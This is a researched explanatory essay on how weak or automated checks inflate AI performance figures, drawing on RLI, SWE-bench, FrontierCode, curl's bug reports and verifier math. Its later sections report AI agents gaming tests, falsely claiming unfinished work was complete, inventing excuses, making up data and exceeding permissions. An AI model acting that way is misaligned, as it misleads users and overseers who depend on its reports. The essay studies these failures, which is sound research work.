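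Yet the judge may have caught most of the bad work. People rejected 225 of GPT-5.5's projects, and if the judge approved only 28 of those, it caught 88% of the bad work. The 12% it missed would still be enough to almost triple the apparent success rate, because bad work was so much more common than good work. If people had accepted 90% of the projects, missing the same share of bad work would have raised the apparent success rate by only about one percentage point.

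The Center attributes the judge's mistakes to the difficulty of inspecting the work. Judging a project properly means opening its files in professional software, using that software competently and looking at the result as a client would. Using such software is one of the things AI agents do worst, so an AI judge shares the AI workers' weaknesses. This can lead to a false acceptance, as with the bathroom, where a judge that can't reliably inspect the 3D model has only the attractive picture to go on.

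The calibration probably made matters worse. Earlier AI models often delivered broken or obviously amateurish work, which is easy to reject. A threshold set on that work is little evidence of how the judge will handle a polished picture that hides a bad model. Even on the earlier work, the judge matched the total number of projects people approved, but it may not have approved the same ones.

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). A developer can therefore use it to check whether a new model is better than the last one, but its rankings don't show how much of the work is fit for a client to buy. The critic in the worker-critic loop is also an AI that inspects files, so it may well be better at removing visible faults than hidden ones.

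### Longer projects were no harder

The success rates of the models tested in July stayed level or rose slightly as the time a person would need for the work increased. In the MIT study, too, success rates barely changed with task length. The agents still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing recorded music or playtesting a fast-moving game. But they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours.

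The trend is uncertain, though, because there were so few successes. GPT-5.5 had only 15, which leaves a handful in each group when projects are grouped by length. The figures may also understate how much success falls with length. Judges in the original study had a limit of about 20 minutes, whether the professional had spent two hours on the project or a hundred, so they may have missed more faults in the larger projects.

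### Why similar models scored 70% elsewhere

In the MIT ratings, the best models of late 2025 produced usable answers to about 70% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The best agent in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025, scored 2.5%. The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude from this gap that AI work looks fine until somebody inspects it properly.

Work on the index had to match a professional's, which is a higher bar than the MIT one of being usable without editing. Raising the MIT bar to an average worker's standard lowered the success rate by only 10 percentage points, so a higher bar of that kind explains only a small part of the gap. However, matching a real professional's work is probably harder than matching a rater's memory of an average worker.

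The MIT raters and the index's judges also inspected the work differently. The raters read a short text, while the judges opened drawings, videos or 3D models and compared them with finished professional versions. The judges also knew which version came from AI, and their training covered typical AI faults, whereas the raters didn't know that AI had written the answers. That knowledge may have made the judges stricter as well as more observant.

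GDPval helps to separate these explanations. Its experts also compared AI work with a professional's, and they spent nearly ten times as long on their first judgment of a task as the index's judges did. Yet GPT-5 matched or beat the professional on 39% of GDPval tasks, compared with only 1.7% of the index's projects. A demanding comparison and a long inspection evidently aren't enough on their own to push scores close to zero.

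Much of the gap must therefore come from the work itself. GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the MIT tasks needed only text. Many of the index's projects involve animation, sound or 3D design, which agents in 2025 had poor tools for making and inspecting. The MIT team also kept tasks on which a language model seemed likely to save time, while Mazeika and colleagues dropped the kinds of writing that AI already did well.

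To measure the effect of checking alone, we would need to judge the same work twice, once with a weak check and once with a strong one. The closest comparison here is between people and the weaker automated judge, which gave the same GPT-5.5 work a success rate 2.9 times as high. But 70% is 28 times 2.5%, so a check that much weaker would explain only part of the gap. We can't tell from the experiment whether a hurried client would miss more or less than the automated judge did.

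## Would maintainers accept AI code that passes its tests?

In software, it is easy to compare a weak check with a strong one, because a project's automatic tests and its experienced developers can judge the same AI-written code. In a comparison METR published in March 2026, developers accepted only about two in five of the AI changes that passed the tests. But they also rejected about a third of the changes written by people, which makes the result harder to interpret.

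### How a project checks new code

An open-source project's code is public, and anyone can propose a change to it, called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, reads the pull request and either merges it into the shared code or asks for corrections.

The change usually has to pass the project's unit tests as well. A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For a function that converts miles to kilometres, a test might supply 10 and check that the result is 16.09. The test takes a fraction of a second, but it can't detect that the code is hard to read or that the project already has a function for the same job.

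SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for AI coding, uses such tests. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the AI receives a real bug report or feature request (an "issue") and the code as it stood before a human developer dealt with it. The AI doesn't see the tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The AI gets credit only if every test passes.

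### Four maintainers and 296 AI changes

METR recruited four maintainers from three of these projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. They also reviewed 47 merged changes that human developers had written for the same issues. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change, although they may have recognised some of the merged ones or guessed from the style that others came from an AI.

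The maintainers couldn't run tests during the review, so METR told them that the changes had already passed. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient because maintainers normally expect contributors to supply tests. In its main analysis, METR counted any change that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers would reject.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though their projects had already merged all of them. Many of the rejections were over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated around 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Because the maintainers rejected about a third of the work their projects had merged, they might also have accepted some of the rejected AI changes in a different review. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of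 34% would score 50%.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the tests' pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Those two gaps and the 68% are enough to work out the approximate averages behind them:

| | AI changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 57.6% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 22.7% | 68% |
| Accepted, after the adjustment | 33.4% | 100% |

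The adjustment is rough. With only 47 human changes, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The human changes also had an advantage, because most developers revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and the AI models couldn't. But at any plausible baseline, the tests overstated the AI's success.

### Broken code and untidy code

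The maintainers also gave their main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so they should have failed the tests. Others worked, as the tests indicated, but fell short of the maintainers' higher standard because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. An employer who only needs the code to run would care far more about the first group than the second.

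The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its changes passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 often produced working but untidy code where its predecessor had failed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly wrote tidier code. GPT-5's code was noticeably less tidy than that of the Anthropic models.

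Fussiness about small details doesn't explain most of the gap. Even when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The choice of check also affects how long a task the AI seems able to handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when tests judged its work, but only on tasks of about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Neither figure is precise, because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference solid.

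### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another, the issue described one bug, but the tests also required fixes for two others.

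Some models passed such tests anyway because the answers were in their training data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix, including the line numbers, from only a problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

METR counted every change that failed the tests as unacceptable, which may have been wrong if tests reject good code. It checked this by showing maintainers 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues. They found acceptable work on only one issue, and correcting for this barely changed the results. The sample was small and not random, but OpenAI's much higher figure doesn't contradict METR's result, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models tended to fail.

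OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the most common complaint from engineers was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones.

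### What one attempt can show

METR doesn't conclude that AI can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with style and conventions. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

A smaller METR pilot from August 2025 suggests that a rejected change can still be a useful draft. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of its changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one didn't do what the task required. Developers often train models against automatic tests, which may be one reason they miss requirements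 that such tests don't cover.

METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an AI-written change that had passed the tests. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so starting from the AI's version would save time if finding its problems took less than about 50 minutes. These are rough estimates by people who don't maintain the projects.

In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, perhaps partly because they had to repair the AI's code. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed developers up. METR couldn't measure the gain reliably, because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study.

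It is unclear whether AI is improving more slowly when judged by maintainers than when judged by tests. In the March study, the adjusted acceptance rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the test pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could well be chance. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test pass rate.

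An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Are LLMs not getting better*, goes much further and concludes from METR's data that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. A flat line fitted the acceptance rates better than a gently rising one, with Brier scores (average squared errors, so lower is better) of 0.0100 and 0.0129. But five models are too few to distinguish a flat line from a slow rise, and later models have made large gains on a benchmark designed to reflect maintainers' standards.

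### How FrontierCode grades a change

That benchmark is FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition launched in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers created 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For each one, the developers wrote down the requirements a change would have to meet for them to merge it.

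Some of these criteria are "blockers", faults for which a maintainer would refuse the change outright. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability. Different criteria need different checks:

| What a maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt when a valid solution uses other names |
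| Does it break anything or fail the project's style checks? | The project's own automatic checks |
| Does it alter only what it needs to? | Limits on which files and how many lines it may change |
| Are the AI's own tests any good? | They must fail on the old code |
| Is the code well designed and readable? | A language model reviews it against written criteria |

The tests must fail on the old code because a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. Suppose a function converts miles to kilometres by multiplying by 1.5 instead of 1.609. An AI could correct the number and add a test that 0 miles equals 0 kilometres. That test would have passed before the correction too, so it wouldn't fail if the mistake came back.

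One FrontierCode task shows a problem that running the code can miss. The AI had to write a helper called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning a program prints. The helper adds "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems. Some warnings are several lines long, and the maintainer wanted every line to go through the helper, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the others directly to standard error.

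Users see the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would not reveal the difference. But if a developer later changed LOG_WARNING to write warnings to a file, the maintainer's version would send the whole message there, while Claude's would send only the first line and keep printing the rest on the screen until someone found and corrected each of these places. This fault was a blocker, so Claude's change scored zero. Claude's version would still be good enough for a program that its author will throw away next week.

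People wrote FrontierCode's criteria, but programs and language models apply them, so the score is a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. To make the prediction more reliable, the task writers tried to get bad solutions past their own criteria and checked that good but unusual ones would pass. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this makes the grading harder for outsiders to check.

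### Scores from June to November

The June scores covered three overlapping sets of tasks, called Diamond, Main and Extended. Cognition released version 2.0 in October.

| | Tasks | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Diamond, the 50 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| June 2026 | Main, the 100 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| June 2026 | Extended, all 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
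| September 2026 | Version 1.1, Main | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% |
| October 2026 | Version 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| November 2026 | Version 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

The apparent fall in scores between September and October came with a harder version of the benchmark, so it doesn't mean that AI got worse. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the new version has 43% more blockers, and its model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the new version also widened the gap between strong and weak models.

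Scores on the same version are comparable, and they show fast progress. On version 2.0, Anthropic reports 32.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A change that fails a blocker gets zero, and one that clears them all can still lose points on minor criteria, so these scores understate the share of changes that clear every blocker. For Claude Fable 5.2, that share must be at least 49.1%.

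Cognition has a conflict of interest, because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own coding models. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a new model that scored 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, and cost 64% less. But SWE-2 scored only 23.9% on version 2.0, more than 8 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Cognition published this result itself, which suggests that it didn't design the new version to favor its own product.

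Human code doesn't always meet this standard either. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Its audits often found cases that the merged code didn't handle, and in one project an AI agent found a security flaw, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

### When AI submissions multiply

A maintainer's review takes time, and AI has made it much easier to produce work for maintainers to review. One well-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. curl used to offer a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reported a real security flaw. During 2025, it received a flood of AI-written reports, many of them about flaws that didn't exist. In January 2026, seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced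 an open source project*.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, had already tried several ways to stop these reports. According to LWN, a free-software news site, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning submitters didn't work because they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little, but not enough. By February, curl had ended its bounty for reports.

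The junk then largely disappeared, but the number of reports kept growing. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all involved AI. Around 15–16% described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the surge in junk reports. Closing the bounty removed a reason to send junk, but AI tools were also improving, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the decline in junk.

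Better reports didn't make the maintainers' work easier. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. At one a day and a confirmation rate of 15.5%, about 57 reports a year would describe real vulnerabilities, and maintainers would have to rule out about 308 others. For each real vulnerability, Stenberg and his colleagues have to assess how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the flaw appeared and publish an explanation. He considers the large number of good reports a much harder problem than the junk reports were.

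The reports still need an expert's judgment, because AI is better at finding something wrong than at judging how much it matters. In Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers' verdicts on 45 findings from an AI scanner were:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| A security vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real fault, although only five were security vulnerabilities. One finding was completely wrong, and its recommended fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Anyone who accepted all 45 because most were right would have made that part of curl less secure.

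AI also helps check code. Stenberg says that AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year. On complicated changes, AI reviewers often find another fault after human reviewers have run out of objections. People notice other things, such as whether a change suits the project's overall design, and he doesn't think AI reviewers are good enough to replace them.

When Stenberg asked on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same rise in reports. The poll was informal, and people from overloaded projects were probably more likely to answer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

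The overload has changed how curl checks reports. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg says over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws before users receive a fix, but says the maintainers can't keep up otherwise. He also intends to reject more reports of flaws that don't hurt any users, such as those that arise only from unlikely combinations of settings.

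## Why is AI strongest where work can be checked cheaply?

AI does some of its best work under very strict checks, as long as a computer can apply them, even though stricter checks lowered its success rate on office tasks, freelance projects and code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. These projects included rewriting existing programs, finding security flaws and optimising code. The agents were significantly weaker on problems that required strategic judgment.

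In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can finish versions of this task that would take a person weeks. The copy has to behave like the original, which is a high standard, but it is easy to check by running both programs on the same input and comparing the results.

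A program can check thousands of attempts before any person sees the work, whereas a maintainer has to read every change and a client has to open every file. Developers can use such a program to train the model, and they or their customers can later use it to pick out the model's good attempts.

### Training on automatic marks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. When a program can compute the score, for example by comparing an answer with an answer key or by running tests, developers call the reward verifiable.

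Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training makes the model more likely to repeat each right attempt, in proportion to how far its score is above the average (0.75), and less likely to repeat each wrong one, in proportion to how far its score is below (0.25). If all eight attempts are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. If the checking program mistakenly gives a point to a wrong attempt, training reinforces that mistake as much as it would a right answer.

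The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable. A memo on business strategy has almost none of them:

| Property | Problem with a strategy memo |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Two directors may want opposite things |
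| A check takes seconds | The results take months to arrive |
| Many checks can run at once | Each memo needs an experienced reader |
| The check closely tracks quality | A good strategy can fail through bad luck |
| It is easy to rank many solutions | Few readers could put twenty similar memos in order |

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks to compare them with. METR's contrast between easily verified work and strategic judgment is better evidence, although strategic judgment may also be harder for other reasons.

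People can often make work easier to check by preparing in advance, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes thorough tests. This preparation can take a lot of work, as it did for FrontierCode.

A quick check may also cover only part of the work. Wei says that a website like Instagram takes a team years to build, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see whether photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. Training against that check would reward a working site equally whether or not it leaked passwords.

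### Trying again until something passes

A verifier remains useful after training, because an AI can make many attempts and deliver only one that passes. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, so the number of failed attempts doesn't matter.

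Let p be the chance that a single attempt is right. The chance that it is wrong is 1 − p, so n independent attempts are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the verifier never makes a mistake, the AI can deliver correct work whenever at least one attempt is right. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 98.8% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). If a check can identify the successful attempt, the AI becomes fairly dependable without any change to the model.

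Now suppose the verifier accepts all correct work but also a share f of faulty work. Of all attempts, a share p is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p) × f is faulty and passes anyway. The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

Out of 100 attempts with a 20% success rate, the verifier accepts the 20 correct ones. If it falsely accepts 10% of the other 80, another 8 pass, and 20 out of 28 accepted attempts (71%) are correct. If it falsely accepts half of them, another 40 pass, and only 20 out of 60 (33%) are correct. On harder tasks, the same verifiers do much worse:

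| Share of faulty work accepted | Correct among accepted, 20% chance per attempt | Correct among accepted, 2% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 96% | 67% |
| 10% | 71% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% | 4% |

Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't raise any of these percentages. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index had the same problem because, although it caught most bad work, it reviewed far more bad work than good.

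A verifier that accepts faulty work makes the AI look more efficient, because the AI needs fewer attempts to produce something that passes. It needs 5 attempts on average with a perfect verifier, 3.6 with one that accepts 10% of faulty work, and 1.7 with one that accepts 50%. An employer who judged the system by how quickly it delivered work would therefore prefer the least accurate verifier.

### When attempts are not independent

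The 98.8% figure assumes that every attempt on every task has a 20% chance of success, whatever happened before. But a model often repeats the same misunderstanding across attempts. Suppose it gets 80% of its attempts right on a quarter of the tasks and can't do the rest at all. Its average is still 20%, but 20 attempts now produce a correct answer on only about 25% of tasks. An employer can find out which case applies by running several attempts on each of a sample of tasks and seeing whether the successes are spread across the tasks or concentrated in a few.

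The verifier's mistakes may not be independent. If a set of tests includes no negative numbers, every program that fails only on negative numbers will pass. An AI that keeps revising its work until it passes may eventually find such a gap, and the tests will then pass its faulty work more often than they pass ordinary faulty work.

### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematical proof is about as exacting as work can be, because one false step can ruin a proof of any length. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. Its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary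 computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

Each step of a Lean proof is written in a formal language and must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. Lean checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. It can repeat this check for as many attempts as the AI makes, and an elegant style doesn't affect the result. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read that statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

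Without a proof checker such as Lean, AI's mathematics is much less trustworthy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists compelling but false proofs among the known errors of current models. A false proof that looks right could waste weeks of a mathematician's time, but rejecting it with Lean would take almost no effort.

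### Work that only looks finished

Most office work has no equivalent of Lean. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that models often oversell their results, play down problems, stop early and make sloppy work look complete. ("Misaligned" means that a model isn't really trying to do what its developers or users want.) He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks, and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

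Greenblatt doesn't think AI is weak in general. Its extremely high performance on tasks that are easy and cheap to verify led him to forecast that more powerful AI will arrive sooner than he had previously expected, according to a companion post from the same month (Redwood Research, 2026).

One of Greenblatt's examples shows how unfinished work can pass a test. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks, so that a user could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones, and the model didn't add the interruptions. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model said it had deliberately left the old code in place to keep the old functions available. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

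In another case, a model ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found out only when he tried to use the machines. He also had several agents work in parallel on raising a score, then asked a model to combine their methods and describe the differences. One method had scored high by blatantly cheating. A careful reader could have noticed this from the model's summary, but the model didn't point it out until he asked.

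He tried to keep the model from stopping early by giving it stricter and stricter instructions. He gave it a checklist to complete before finishing, and later a mechanism that let it stop only after it had written a sentence promising that the work was complete. The model sometimes wrote the sentence when the work wasn't complete. Sometimes it cited a lack of time, although he had set no time limit. His final set-up mostly solved the problem, but it made the work slower and more bloated.

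### Why training could produce this

Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If two research reports look equally good to the grader but one skips the difficult analysis, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't reward the extra work. If the grader marks a report down for a disclosed gap but not for a hidden one, training discourages honesty.

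This explanation fits the models' behavior, since they tended to skip the parts that were hardest to do and hardest for a program to check. But Greenblatt can't see how Anthropic trains its models, and he presents the cause as a guess. In many cases, he also finds it hard to tell whether the model wasn't trying or wasn't able. He suspects something closer to habit combined with wishful reasoning, and doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging the work.

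Earlier research had shown that human approval can be a poor reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human preferences, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at getting the answers right. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming. The models were much weaker than today's, but the reward had the same flaw Greenblatt describes, because it measured whether an answer seemed right to the person judging it.

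Bowkis and colleagues explain that this makes later review harder because training removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to find. Training on approval can therefore lower the observed error rate more than the true one.

### How much rests on one person's experience

Greenblatt's account comes mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and from other people's impressions. He gives examples rather than counts. He saw cheating in well over half of attempts on some kinds of task, but he doesn't know how widely that applies. Unlike most users, he often leaves agents to work alone for a long time on problems near the limit of their ability. He expects much less trouble when a person works closely with the AI on ordinary programming. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less but is also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

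Other users describe similar behaviour in replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong. One developer wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then called the failing test an old problem, almost never checking whether that was true. The head of a security company reported that when models have no real flaw to report, they list accurate but harmless findings, such as that a page has no login when it was never meant to have one. People who have had trouble are more likely to write about it, so these replies are evidence that the behaviour exists, but not of how common it is.

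### Is it a serious fault or a passing one?

The researchers who replied disagreed mainly about how much the behaviour matters. An AI company employee who had described current models as "pretty aligned" accepted that Greenblatt's way of working brings out more of it than he had expected. But he argued that it comes from learned habits rather than strategy, which makes it easier to detect and measure. He pointed out that models don't secretly pursue their own long-term goals, as many researchers had feared they might by now, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this.

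An employer can't rely on a model to report whether its work is finished, because models don't reliably admit their mistakes. In one case published by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model replied with invented technical details and a claim that checking would cause further delay. Anthropic's examples came from various versions of the model, so this one may not have involved the final version. Asking is still worthwhile because it takes only a few seconds.

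The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that models are becoming better aligned as they grow more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes of the work people give them. In his reply to Greenblatt, he called overselling a real problem of this kind and said developers are making progress on it.

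Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that honest mistakes could turn out to be a more serious problem than lack of effort. People can notice when a model isn't trying, because it shows even on fairly easy tasks. But a model that tries hard and isn't good enough may produce a solution that looks right to both people and the model. The distinction matters less to an employer than to a safety researcher, because a wrong forecast does the same harm whether the model was careless or mistaken. But the remedy differs, because asking a model whether it has skipped anything can't reveal a mistake it doesn't recognise.

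One commenter also observed that people in large organisations hide their mistakes and exaggerate too, for a similar reason: looking competent helps them get hired and promoted. Greenblatt says that if a colleague behaved like these models, he would consider that person pathologically dishonest. A fair comparison would need people and AI to do the same hard-to-check work.

### Measurements of false reports

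*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a study by Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, came close to that comparison by examining how agents and people carried out the same tasks. The agents finished 88% faster and cost over 90% less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to hide the gaps. In one task, an agent filled in a spreadsheet with plausible numbers instead of reporting that it couldn't read the pictures of bills. Someone who saw only the spreadsheet would have no reason to doubt it, much as a client would have no reason to doubt the bathroom picture that GPT-5.5 hadn't made from its 3D model.

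In its broader findings from early 2026, METR reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive actions or exceeded their permissions to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. METR gathered these incidents from published reports, private reports by AI companies and its own tests. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme actions to gain long-term power. These incidents can't show how often an ordinary job goes wrong, but they show that the behaviour isn't limited to one researcher or one company's models.

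The most extreme rates come from tasks that no model can complete honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures:

| Model | What it did on impossible coding tasks | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tried to cheat the tests | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | Falsely said it had completed the task | 29% |

The two rates measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. They also don't apply to everyday work, where most tasks are possible. But employers sometimes unknowingly ask for the impossible, such as an analysis of a file that is missing half its data. The useful answer is then that the task can't be done, and a false report of success is especially harmful.

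Whether a scorer accepts cheating can change a result enormously. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes METR's attempt to estimate how long a task, in human working time, the model can handle:

| Treatment of the attempts that METR flagged | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
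| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these estimates robust, and even the standard one could plausibly be from 5 to 40 hours. But the same model looked at least 24 times as capable on the same test when the scorer accepted the flagged attempts. Automatic tests take little effort to run, but someone still has to find out how the AI passed them.

### Can another AI do the checking?

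A second AI can review the work, but its judgment can go wrong in the same way as the work it is reviewing. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist of several models' verdicts on whether the claims are accurate, the logic is consistent, the main idea is new and the writing is readable. He sees this as an extension of what mathematicians do with Lean and programmers do with unit tests, although Lean applies fixed rules rather than making a judgment.

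If two reviewers each accept 10% of faulty work and make their mistakes independently, only 1% gets past both. For an AI that is right 20% of the time, the second review raises the share of accepted work that is correct from 71% to 96%. If both reviewers miss the same faults, the share stays at 71%, and the second review adds expense and false confidence without catching any more faults.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if they already considered it probable. In over ten million trials, they gave twelve models suggested answers from outside sources, such as tools. One of their illustrations is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. If a faulty calculator gives 137, checking the last digit won't reveal the error, and if the model was already inclined to answer 137, the calculator reinforces its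 mistake.

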